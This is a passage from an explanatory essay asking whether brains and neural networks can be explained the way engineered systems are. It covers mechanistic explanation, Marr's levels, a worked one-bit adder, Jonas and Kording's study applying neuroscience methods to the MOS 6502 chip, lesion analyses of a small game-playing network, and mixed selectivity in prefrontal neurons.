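# Can brains be explained the way engineered systems are? What comparisons between neuroscience and neural network interpretability support

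## What counts as explaining a brain, a machine or a neural network?

Engineers usually explain a machine by dividing it into parts, saying what each part does, and showing how the parts together produce the behaviour of the whole. This method explains a computer processor completely. One block fetches the next instruction from memory, another turns it into electrical signals, and those signals switch other blocks on and off. These blocks are the registers, which hold a few numbers, and the arithmetic logic unit, which adds and subtracts them. Engineers can explain how that unit adds by dividing it into smaller parts, and so on down to the transistors, which are electrically controlled switches.

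Nobody can yet give such an account of a human brain or of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and people disagree about whether anybody could. Some think that a brain has parts with functions, much as a processor does, and that neuroscience lacks only data or good methods. Others think brains may not divide up that way. Researchers have the same argument in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations, even though they can inspect every number inside the network. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience's methods on a processor, reasoning that it is easier to judge what a method reveals when one already knows what a satisfying answer looks like. People still disagree about what would count as a satisfying answer for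 brains and language models.

### Neurons and units

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, if enough of them arrive close together, sends a brief electrical pulse down a fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the pulse usually releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses vary widely in strength, and their strengths change with experience, which is a good part of learning. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Jonas and Kording count hundreds of types, compared with a single type of transistor in the chip they chose.

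An artificial neural network copies the outline of this arrangement and leaves out nearly all of the biology. It consists of units, and each unit is a small piece of arithmetic. The unit takes the numbers that reach it, multiplies each by a weight (the number that sets how strongly one unit affects another), adds up the results together with a constant, and puts the total through a simple rule. A common rule replaces negative totals with zero:

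activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and a constant of 0, the total is −2, so the activation (the unit's output for that input) is 0. Activations change with every input, but the weights stay fixed after training.

Training starts from random weights. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates what small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process with the next example. A language model is a large network trained this way to predict the next fragment of a text. Nobody picks the weights, which is why researchers like to say that people grow networks rather than build them. When training ends, there is no list of what each unit is for.

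### Explaining by decomposition

Decomposition means dividing a system into parts whose separate operations and connections account for what the whole does. It depends on many small claims, called functional attributions, that a particular part performs a particular function (for instance, that the arithmetic logic unit adds). It also works only for suitable kinds of systems.

In *The architecture of complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962), an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, called a system nearly decomposable if much more interaction happens within its parts than between them. His example was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Heat passes quickly through the partitions and slowly through the walls, so each room settles to a single temperature long before the differences between rooms even out. Someone studying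 one room over a short period can therefore ignore the other rooms, and someone studying the building over a long period can treat each room as having one temperature and ignore the cubicles. This makes the explanation manageable, because at each scale most of the detail can be left out without much loss.

Engineers build near-decomposability into processors. Simon expected to find it in living things too, because a complicated system can evolve far more easily through stable subassemblies than by coming together all at once. Paul Cilliers, who wrote an introduction to a reprint of Simon's essay, thought this assumption a little optimistic. He argued that real systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and that the effects of these connections are difficult to predict in general because they are nonlinear. He preferred to call complex systems both decomposable and non-decomposable,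 a claim that is hard to test as it stands. But his underlying worry is sound. A weak connection can have a large effect, so near-decomposability has to be established for each system and each scale.

Philosophers of science reached a similar picture by studying how biologists explain things. To explain how a cell makes proteins, biologists describe a mechanism and rarely cite a law. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993) presented the search for mechanisms as a kind of reverse engineering that relies on decomposition and on localization (assigning each operation to a part). Carl Craver later developed the account for neuroscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) broadly defines the mechanism for a phenomenon as consisting of parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for it.

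Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, use the heart as their example. Its four chambers contract and relax, its four valves stop the blood from flowing backwards, and the layout and timing of these operations make the whole thing a pump. Pumping depends on how the parts are organized, unlike the heart's mass, which is just the sum of the masses of its parts. The account also extends in both directions, since a chamber is itself a mechanism and the heart is part of the circulatory system. Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that a mechanism in nature does not explain anything. Hearts pumped long before anyone explained them, and the explanation was a model that people could draw and reason with. Similarly, a person who has the complete file of a network's weights has the mechanism but still lacks the explanation.

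Accounts of mechanism differ on how independent the parts must be. James Woodward, another philosopher in this tradition, requires that one could in principle change how one part behaves without disturbing the rules that the others follow. Stuart Glennan at first went further and required parts that one could take out and study elsewhere. The encyclopedia's broad definition includes neither requirement. That makes it much safer to say that brains contain mechanisms, but the claim then gives less reason to expect something like an engineer's diagram. Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, keep the stricter reading, on which mechanistic explanation is localization plus decomposition, and argue that neuroscience already has explanations that use neither. If they are right, philosophers must either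 stretch the word "mechanistic" or accept that some good explanations in biology are not mechanistic. The dispute is partly about that word and partly about whether one can explain a brain well without assigning its parts their own functions.

### Marr's three levels and a one-bit adder

A complete explanation of the processor covers more than its parts. In the early 1980s David Marr, who studied vision, proposed that explaining an information-processing system requires answering three kinds of question. The computational level concerns what the system does and why that is the right thing to do. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents information and what steps it takes. The implementation level concerns which physical parts carry out those steps. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend this scheme for artificial networks as well as brains. They complain that interpretability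 research has mostly worked on implementation and left the computational level relatively unexplored.

A one-bit adder, one of the small circuits inside the arithmetic logic unit, fits into a few paragraphs at all three levels.

At the computational level, it adds three binary digits: A and B, which are the two digits in one column of a sum, and C, the carry from the column to the right. The total lies between 0 and 3, so the answer takes two binary digits, a sum digit S that stays in the column and a carry digit K that moves to the next one. In arithmetic, A + B + C = 2K + S. There are only eight possible inputs, so a truth table can list everything the adder ever does:

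| A | B | C | Carry out (K) | Sum (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The "why" is the column addition children learn, done in base two. Eight of these adders in a row can add two eight-digit binary numbers. In the simplest arrangement, only the carry passes from one adder to the next, which makes the row a very clear example of near-decomposability.

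At the algorithmic level, the adder works through logic gates, which are circuits that turn two binary inputs into one binary output. An AND gate gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is, and an XOR gate gives 1 if the two inputs differ. The usual recipe is:

S = (A XOR B) XOR C

K = (A AND B) OR (C AND (A XOR B))

If A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1, then A XOR B is 1 because A and B differ. That matches C, so S is 0. A AND B is 0, but C AND (A XOR B) is 1, so K is 1. Writing K before S gives 10 in binary, which is two.

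The implementation level consists of transistors, each with three terminals. In the type that matters here, a high voltage on one terminal lets current flow between the other two. Two transistors in series between an output wire and ground, with a resistor connecting that wire to the power supply, make a NAND gate, which is an AND gate with its answer reversed. The output stays high unless both transistors are on, when current flows through them to ground and the output drops. Adding one more transistor with its own resistor reverses the answer again and gives AND, and four NAND gates make an XOR. Whether the gates belong to the algorithm or to the hardware is a slightly arbitrary choice. Each transistor in the adder only connects or disconnects two wires, and the addition comes from how the transistors are arranged.

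The levels constrain one another only loosely. In the 2016 preprint of their article, Jonas and Kording noted that each level leaves room for several solutions at the level below. The adder is an example. A different circuit can set the carry K to 1 when at least two of the three inputs are 1, then use K to compute the sum digit S, which is 1 if all three inputs are 1, or if at least one input is 1 and K is 0. This circuit gives the same outputs as the first on all eight rows but never compares A with B.

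Artificial units can compute the same outputs in yet another way. Let T be the total A + B + C, and take three units with activations T, max(0, T − 1) and max(0, T − 2). The carry K is the second activation minus the third, and the sum digit S is the first, minus twice the second, plus twice the third. For T = 3, the activations are 3, 2 and 1, so K = 1 and S = 1. The second unit measures how far the total exceeds one, and both outputs need it. This is a correct description of what the unit does, but it doesn't match the function of any gate, and a researcher looking for the XOR unit would not find one.

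### Four tests of understanding

Someone who claims to understand a system may mean that they can predict what it will do, control it, repair it or replace one of its parts, or describe it briefly in a way another person can follow. A person can do any one of these without being able to do all the others.

*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), a well-known satire, uses repair as the test of an explanation. Lazebnik, a biologist who worked on cell death, imagined his colleagues trying to fix a broken transistor radio with the methods of their own field. They buy many working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see what happens. Sometimes this is enough. If a component is red in the working radios but black and smelling of burnt paint in the broken one, replacing it will probably fix the radio, even if the person replacing it doesn't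 know what it does. So repair can succeed without explanation. But the radio also has tunable components, and a badly tuned radio looks the same and has the same connections as a well-tuned one, so the biologists can't fix it, although a trained repairman can.

Lazebnik attributed the difference to language. An engineer's circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives the key quantities for each component, so another engineer can recognise an amplifier in a device they have never seen before. The biologist's diagram has a favourite protein in the middle, joined to everything else by two-way arrows. In Brown's (2014) retelling, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, the engineer is finished once the circuit diagram is drawn, and can then understand and reproduce the radio. That is right only if the diagram includes the quantities, because a map of the connections alone would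 leave out the tuning.

Jonas and Kording draw a more demanding test from Lazebnik. By this test, someone understands a brain region when they can describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them so accurately that a synthetic component could replace it. But someone can pass the test while knowing little about how the original component works. For example, someone who knew the one-bit adder's truth table but nothing about gates could replace the adder with a memory chip that stores the table's eight rows, and the processor would run as before, apart from its speed.

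Artificial neural networks are the clearest case of prediction and control without understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can compute a network's output for any input and intervene anywhere inside it as precisely as they like, yet still not understand it. They predict the output by running the network. Control can be even easier, since anyone can turn up a radio's volume without knowing what an amplifier is. People can also understand a system without being able to control or predict it. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead but cannot control them. The equations for a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) are short, but small errors in the starting position grow so fast that nobody can predict its swings for long.

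The short description is the hardest of the four to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression. On their account, a person understands a set of observations if they have an explanation that is much shorter than the observations and lets them reproduce those observations or predict new ones. They note that a zip file is also shorter than the original but doesn't help anyone understand it, so they add the condition that a person must be able to follow the description. Whether someone can follow it depends on what they already know. Lazebnik observes that the inside of the radio would overwhelm the average biologist, while an engineer would understand it easily. So when someone calls a brain or a network incomprehensible, they may be describing the system itself or the limits of the concepts people have so far.

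### What researchers have instead of a diagram

Neither brains nor trained networks come with a circuit diagram, but the main methods of neuroscience and neural network interpretability each recover part of what one would show. A connectome, which is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, corresponds to the diagram's wiring.

Ablation means removing or silencing a part to see what changes. Neuroscientists usually call it a lesion when the part is damaged and inactivation when it is switched off temporarily. The danger is in naming a part after what goes wrong without it. Lazebnik's biologists, studying a radio, find that the music stops when they disconnect a long extendable metal object, so they call it the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory then finds radios that play without it and need a graphite object instead. Both laboratories' results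 are correct, but neither has identified what its object does. The two objects are aerials for different wavebands, with a switch between them.

Other methods relate activity to the outside world. An encoding model predicts neural activity from the stimulus or the task. For example, it might predict how fast a certain neuron will fire in response to a picture. A decoder uses the activity to predict the stimulus or what the animal is about to do. Researchers call decoders probes when they apply them to artificial networks.

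Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input or task that a network represents, such as an edge in an image or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, and its representation is often spread over many units. A circuit is a set of connected units that carry out one computation together, and neuroscientists use the word in the same way for neurons. He and colleagues list three assumptions behind the field, each of which could be false: that features are the basic thing to analyse, that the weights connect features into circuits, and that the same features and circuits turn up in different networks.

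Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the intermediate steps in an explanation of a network to closely match the network's activations, layer by layer; matching its outputs is not enough. The same standard, applied to circuits, separates the two adders. "It checks whether A and B differ, and then brings in the carry" is true of the first adder and false of the second, although no test of their outputs alone could tell them apart.

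## Could the methods of neuroscience explain a computer chip?

Neuroscientists have no easy way to find out whether a new method of analysing recordings works. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas explains that they need the right data to tell whether an analysis is useful, but need a working analysis to tell whether the data are useful. He and Kording avoided this problem by recording from a chip, because they already knew how it worked.

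The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and (in a nearly identical version) the Atari Video Game System. A group called Visual6502 had already dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and used the pictures to work out the position and connections of 3,510 transistors. From the circuit's layout, they inferred another 1,018 transistors that act as the resistor in the NAND gate. This gave them a complete wiring list, the chip's equivalent of a connectome, which was accurate enough for a simulator to compute the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire while the chip ran a game. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Most brain recordings at the time covered hundreds of cells for tens of minutes.

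Jonas and Kording used three games as "behaviours" (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and simulated ten seconds of each. They could not play the games because the simulator was too slow and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for the controls, so they studied each game as it started up.

### Wiring and lesions

They began with the wiring. They took an algorithm they had built to sort neurons into types by their connections and applied it to the transistors around three of the chip's registers. It picked out a group that holds a value in step with the clock, two groups that mostly invert a signal, and another that controls the flow of data between the registers and a shared set of wires. These differences are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the "cell types" were positions in a circuit, and the sorting gave no idea of what the circuit computes.

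Then they lesioned the chip one transistor at a time. A lesion here meant forcing a transistor permanently on, and a game counted as lost if the chip never got as far as drawing its first frame. Of the transistors, 1,565 made no difference to any game and 1,560 stopped all three. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped exactly one. (The four counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so there is a small slip somewhere.)

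Jonas and Kording call the finding about the 186 transistors grossly misleading in both versions of their paper, because each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that isn't specific to any game. If forcing a transistor on stops Donkey Kong but not the other two games, it can look like a Donkey Kong transistor. In their 2016 preprint, they wrote that one might call such transistors uniquely responsible for the game. They used "uniquely necessary" in the 2017 journal version, which is closer to what a lesion can show. The pattern likely arises because the three programs use different instructions before their first frame, so a fault in a rarely used circuit stops only the program that needs it. If so, a fourth game would produce a different list. A different kind of lesion might too, since forcing a transistor off breaks the circuit in another way.

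### Recording from transistors

In the remaining analyses, Jonas and Kording left the chip intact and examined its activity. They treated each change from off to on as a spike, the counterpart of a neuron's electrical pulse, and the resulting traces looked surprisingly like recordings from neurons.

One of the oldest methods in neuroscience is to measure a neuron's tuning, meaning how its firing rate varies with some property of the stimulus. For each transistor, Jonas and Kording counted the spikes over the previous 100 time steps and plotted the count against the brightness of the pixel that the chip had most recently sent to the screen. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned, some with a neat peak at one brightness. None of the five they displayed plays a direct part in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspect that the tuning comes from the stages of the game. If the program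 does one kind of work while it draws a dark part of the screen and another while it draws a bright part, then any transistor involved in that work will seem tuned to brightness.

Neuroscientists sometimes record from many cells at once and note which of them fire in the same brief interval. When Jonas and Kording did this with 64 transistors during Space Invaders, almost every pair showed little or no correlation, but the number that switched together did not follow the distribution expected of independent transistors. An XOR gate shows how this can happen. If its two inputs are random and unrelated to each other, knowing one input does not help predict the output, so no two of the three signals are correlated. Yet any two of them determine the third. Researchers have also found weak correlations between pairs and strong correlations across groups in neurons, and have often assumed that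 this pattern reveals something about how neurons interact. The chip's parts interact in a very simple way and produce nearly the same statistics, so researchers cannot infer much from the statistics about the kind of interaction that produced them.

Electrodes in brain tissue also pick up the local field potential, which is roughly the summed activity of the cells around the tip. Jonas and Kording imitated it by averaging the switching over a patch of the chip and smoothing the result over time. Different patches had different rhythms, and the signal's strength fell with frequency roughly as a power law. Researchers have interpreted regional rhythms in brains as a clue to how areas communicate, and power laws as a sign that the brain stays near the boundary between order and disorder. In the chip, the rhythms are a by-product of the computation. Someone who modelled the processor as coupled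 oscillators, as neuroscientists often do with brain regions, would describe it accurately in a way but miss everything it does.

They then fed these regional signals into a test called Granger causality, which many neuroscientists use to infer which regions influence which. It compares two predictions of a signal Y. The first uses only Y's own past, and the second adds the past of another signal X:

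Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + a₂₀Y(t−20) + error

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + a₂₀Y(t−20) + b₁X(t−1) + … + b₂₀X(t−20) + error

If the second prediction is reliably better, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. The version used on the chip also takes the other regions into account. Even so, X may not actually cause Y, since anything outside the measured regions that drives X first and Y slightly later will produce the same result. The test correctly showed the instruction decoder influencing the status bits, and the registers influencing the accumulator, which is the register that collects the results of arithmetic. But it also showed two parts of the decoder communicating during Donkey Kong, although they work independently, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall. Somebody without the chip's design could not have told the true findings from the false ones.

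The last analysis applied dimensionality reduction to all 3,510 transistors at once. This technique summarises the activity of many cells by a few underlying patterns that rise and fall over time. Jonas and Kording modelled each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of six such patterns, choosing six because that number gave the most interpretable results. They compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose in the chip they already knew. Two patterns followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading memory and writing to it.

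This analysis was the most successful, in that it recovered signals the chip needs to operate. A neuroscientist who found such a match would usually conclude that the variable is important to the brain. But a person could know that the chip has a clock and a read–write signal without knowing how it adds. The comparison also made matches easier to find, because there were 150 possible pairs of patterns and signals, and the article shows the particularly clear ones.

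### Was it a fair test?

Jonas and Kording advise scepticism about generalising from processors to brains, and they list several differences between the two. Neurons are far slower than transistors and operate much more in parallel, they typically have several orders of magnitude more inputs, and evolution does not work like a small team of engineers. But they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It is small, it has no randomness, and the experimenters could measure and break any part of it.

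The reply is good but incomplete, because a method can also rely on something that brains have and chips lack. Measuring the tuning of single neurons makes more sense if the cells in a brain area share a function, and Jonas and Kording grant that brain areas may be more strongly modular than the chip. They add that this modularity may be an illusion, since responses within one area turn out to be so varied. The study is therefore stronger evidence against some methods than others. Its lesions and Granger analysis required little more than parts that influence one another, but its analysis of rhythms is less telling because a chip's rhythms are only loosely comparable to a brain's.

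Lesions also affect brains differently from chips. *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a commentary by Benster from Stanford's neuroscience institute, compares the chip with an experiment on larval zebrafish by Vladimirov and colleagues. The researchers projected moving stripes beneath the fish, which made them swim as if to hold their place in a current. They recorded nearly all the neurons in the brain and used a laser to destroy small groups that were active when the fish swam. Some of these lesions weakened the swimming. Another, in an area that people thought important for swimming, made the fish swim more often. Damage to a brain tends to change behaviour by degrees, whereas a chip mostly either runs or crashes, so Benster thinks lesions may teach us more about brains. But the redundancy that softens the damage can also let other cells take over, leaving behaviour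 intact even though the destroyed cells normally produced it.

Whole games make poor behavioural tests, a criticism that "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" largely accepts. The paper acknowledges that the lesions could have produced more meaningful results if the processor had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. A researcher who could make it add, then subtract, then copy a number would soon find transistors that mattered for one operation but not the others. The paper argues that neuroscientists face the same problem, because even a simple laboratory task requires an animal to see, pay attention, decide and move, and it is extremely difficult to design one that calls on a single computation. That is a fair defence of the comparison, but it also means that the study is less informative about lesions in general than about lesions combined with a broad task.

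Benster also points out that Jonas and Kording never tried stimulation. The zebrafish researchers did, activating small groups of neurons and watching what followed elsewhere in the brain. On a chip, someone could set the voltage on one transistor's terminals to learn how a transistor works, do the same with a handful to discover the logic gates, and then force inputs into a small circuit to work out that it adds. This approach would probably have worked much better than anything in the study, but it depends on knowing where one circuit ends and the next begins. Benster admits that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy of that kind.

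The objection that limits the study most is that neuroscientists start with a hypothesis, combine several methods and design the next experiment around the results, rather than running a standard analysis and stopping. Jonas and Kording say that they were checking the naive use of these methods, and that they could have looked for adders if they had known the chip contained them. Despite its title, the study therefore tests a set of analyses rather than neuroscientists. Jonas and Kording's summary is that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor but would not do so with their current approaches.

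The little evidence on how far real practice differs from naive practice is not reassuring. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, argues that many analyses fail to test new hypotheses against established facts, and that some use circular reasoning to present existing knowledge as a discovery. He estimates that the problem has affected more than three thousand studies. Good hypotheses are also hard to find. Anyone who has studied electronics knows to look for an adder in a processor, but nobody has a comparable list of parts to look for in the brain. *How brain scientists forgot that brains have owners*, an article in *The Atlantic*, suggests that hypotheses might come from an account of what the animal is doing, which researchers need before they can learn much from recordings. It treats the chip study as an illustration of Marr's remark that nobody could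 understand a bird's flight by studying only feathers.

### Artificial networks as a testing ground

The least disputed part of the study is its advice to test methods on a system whose workings are known. This is routine in other fields, and people well outside the debate about chips have taken it up. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022), for example, recommends such tests for tinnitus research, even on trivial systems.

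Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes using artificial networks as a test system because they are closer to the brain than a chip is. Their units work in parallel, as neurons do, and some networks predict the activity of real neurons fairly well. Researchers can still record and change everything inside them. For Lindsay, a network only has to meet the assumptions of the method under test, even if it doesn't work as a brain does, just as one method can apply to two species that solve a task differently. This requirement rules out some methods, because most networks have no internal noise and no natural counterpart to the local field potential. To test analyses of noise or rhythms, researchers would have to add these features by hand, and the result would depend on how they did it.

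Lindsay later made the case with David Bau, who studies the inner workings of artificial networks. In *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023), they argue that applying neuroscience's methods to artificial networks would provide a much-needed test of those methods. By then Lindsay was proposing a single field for studying brains and networks. According to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* (2024), she told a workshop that neuroscience would benefit most from the merger. The article also describes a test in which her team found that some units in a network trained on images responded only to particular objects. When the team traced the flow of information, they found that these units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify things. This result is similar to the one for the chip's tuned transistors,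 but it comes from a system much more like a brain.

The difficulty is that a trained network, unlike the chip, has no answer key. Lindsay considers this an advantage. Researchers who know the answer can steer a method towards it without noticing, and if they test only on tidy systems they will end up with methods that find tidy mechanisms. She would replace the key with further experiments, and she grades each method by how far it gets:

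- The results are null or uninterpretable.
- They offer some intuition, but nothing precise enough to act on.
- They suggest a specific new experiment.
- Someone runs that experiment, and it confirms the original insight.

Lindsay's example is a network that classifies handwritten digits in images with various kinds of noise added. A form of dimensionality reduction might separate its activity into patterns that vary with the digit and patterns that vary with the noise. This alone is only an observation, like the pattern that followed the chip's clock. But it implies that the noise patterns don't help the network recognise digits, so a researcher can test this by deleting them from the network's activity and checking whether classification improves. If it does, the method has reached the top grade for that network. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and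 report every outcome, because otherwise failures will go unreported.

Testing a claim by predicting the result of an experiment is sensible, but it is a weaker check than comparing the claim with a known answer. Suppose researchers decide that a certain transistor is the Donkey Kong transistor. They predict that Donkey Kong will fail the next time they force that transistor on, and it does, every time. They would find a problem with the claim only if they tried a new game or a different program. The experiment therefore has to go well beyond the conditions that suggested the claim, and it is hard to know how far is enough without a known answer. It seems worthwhile to test methods on both chips and trained networks, because a chip can show that a method misses a mechanism that is certainly there, and a trained network can show whether the method works on something that nobody designed.

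### Every lesion in a network of 19 units

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) continued the chip study's lesion experiment. It also used Space Invaders, but with a network that played the game. An evolutionary algorithm had produced both the network's wiring and its weights. The network had only 19 units, of which twelve received a compressed version of two frames of the game and six represented the possible actions. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person.

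In tests that removed one unit at a time, the network played about as well without output unit 0 and its eleven connections as with them. Yet cutting only one of those connections, from unit 0 back to itself, did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network.

The network was small enough for Fakhar and Hilgetag to trace the reason. Unit 0 is the action "do nothing". One of the inputs excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. When they cut the self-connection, the unit became overactive, and the player stayed still and was shot. When they cut the exciting input as well, the unit went quiet and the network played normally again. Neurologists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, in which a second injury reverses the effect of the first.

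To catch such effects, Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned many combinations of parts and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. They removed the parts one by one in a random order, recorded how much the score changed with each removal, and averaged each part's changes over 1,000 such orders. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares this to an orchestra. Removing one violinist makes little difference because the other violinists cover for them, but the string section as a whole contributes a lot. A player who keeps making mistakes gets a negative value.

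The values of the two connections are easy to calculate if normal play counts as 1, sitting still counts as 0 and the rest of the network stays intact. Of the four combinations, only the one with the exciting input but no self-connection fails. The self-connection adds 1 when the input is present and 0 when it is absent, for an average of ½. The input adds 0 when the self-connection is present and subtracts 1 when it is absent, for an average of −½. Single lesions of the intact network would have shown that the self-connection mattered but given the input a value of zero. In the full analysis, too, the self-connection and unit 0 were highly important, and the input's connection to unit 0 had a large negative value.

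Combining methods did not expose the problem with single lesions. Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion disturbed the correlations between units, as brain-imaging researchers often do. The lesions that disturbed the correlations most tended to hurt the score most, so the two methods supported each other. But the disturbance to the correlations was unrelated to the Shapley values, and removing whole units one at a time had missed the importance of unit 0, even though cutting single connections had picked out its self-connection. Several imperfect methods may therefore fail to correct one another, because they may miss the same things.

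Combined lesions also have limits. The number of combinations doubles with every added part, so for larger systems the Shapley values have to be estimated from a sample of combinations. Fakhar and Hilgetag stress that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes. They understood unit 0 because they could use the values to decide where to look and the circuit was small enough to follow by hand. Their experiment also had no designer's description to check the explanation against, so it is closer to Lindsay's kind of test than to the chip.

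The chip is a clearer case than the brain in one respect, because nobody doubts that it has an explanation, which students of electrical engineering learn. The analyses identified tuned transistors, regional rhythms and the parts needed for Donkey Kong, and they would have done so no matter how good the chip's explanation was. So when the same analyses of a brain produce the same sort of results and no diagram, that isn't evidence for or against brains having the kind of explanation an engineer would give.

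## Do the parts of a brain have functions of their own?

People have given opposite answers to this question for about two hundred years. Franz Joseph Gall divided the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, into organs for 27 faculties, including wit and love of offspring. Pierre Flourens held that every area contributes to every function. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska, 2025) describes how the field came to lean towards Gall's view after researchers found that damage to particular areas impaired patients' language and, later, that single neurons respond to particular things, such as the angle of a line.

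Hardly anyone now defends either extreme. Researchers disagree about how much of the brain resembles the microprocessor, whose parts perform the same functions whichever game is running.

### Neurons that respond to mixtures

A neuron in the prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that matters for planning and following rules, may fire for a green picture during one task but not during another. This response to combinations of task variables is called mixed selectivity. It makes single neurons hard to label, but Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) argued in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* that it makes their signals easier for other neurons to use.

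Suppose a monkey sees a colour (blue or green) and then a shape (square or diamond). It gets a reward for a blue square or a green diamond, and nothing for the other two combinations. A downstream neuron should fire when no reward is coming. Like an artificial unit, it fires only when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the neuron has two inputs, one from a neuron that fires for green and one from a neuron that fires for diamonds, with weights v and w. It fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t. It must stay silent for the blue square, when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must fire for the green square and for the blue diamond, so v and w must each exceed t. Their sum must then exceed 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. But the neuron must also stay silent for the green diamond, so v + w cannot exceed t, and no weights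 meet all these conditions.

A third neuron that fires only for green diamonds solves the problem:

| Stimulus | Neuron 1 (green) | Neuron 2 (diamond) | Neuron 3 (green diamond) | N1 + N2 − 2 × N3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a threshold of ½, the downstream neuron now fires for exactly the two unrewarded combinations. There are 16 ways to choose which of the four stimuli it should fire for. It can manage 14 of them using only the first two neurons, and all 16 when the third is added. The mixing has to be nonlinear, because a neuron that simply summed the first two would add nothing the downstream neuron couldn't already compute.

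Rigotti and colleagues applied this idea to recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order. They estimated how many of the possible groupings of the task's conditions a simple readout could make from the neurons' activity. The number was near the maximum when the monkeys answered correctly and fell when they made mistakes, even though a decoder could still recover which pictures they had seen. This fits the idea that the monkeys relied on the mixing, but the drop could also have accompanied the mistakes without causing them.

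In the example, neuron 3 has a function, which the table gives exactly, but no one could name it without knowing the other two neurons and the readout. In a population of thousands of neurons, each a random mixture, a single neuron doesn't have even that kind of function. A readout could use one subset of neurons as well as another, so the function belongs to the population.

The mixtures may not last. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded from 376 prefrontal neurons while two macaques learned this same rule about colours and shapes from scratch. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze fixed, but as they learned, they increasingly looked away early when no reward was coming. In the first stage of training, the neurons' responses looked like random mixtures, and a decoder could recover the colour, the shape and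 the rewarded combination. By the fourth stage, colour, shape and the shape's width, which had never mattered, were harder to decode, while the rewarded combination was as easy to decode as before. The researchers moved their electrodes between sessions, so they could track changes in the population but not in individual cells.

Whether a neuron counts as mixed or pure depends partly on the variables the experimenter chose. A neuron at the end of this training is mixed if those variables are colour and shape, but pure if the variable is whether a reward is coming. The label also depends on practice, and a monkey that has spent months on one task may have purer neurons than a monkey going about its life. Mixed and pure neurons can also occur together. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) describes prefrontal neurons that responded only to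 a number, or only to the decision about it, among others that combined them.

### One rhythm from many circuits

Even a complete account of one animal's circuit might not apply to the next animal, because structurally different mechanisms can produce the same function. This is called degeneracy, and its best-known demonstration comes from the lobster's stomach.

A small cluster of neurons produces the pyloric rhythm, which works some of the stomach's muscles in a fixed order. A burst from a group of pacemaker neurons inhibits the other cells. As the inhibition wears off, a neuron called LP fires on the rebound, followed by a group called PY, and then the pacemaker neurons fire again. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced this circuit to three model neurons and seven connections. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations of five or six possible strengths for each connection and five or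 six possible sets of electrical properties for each neuron.

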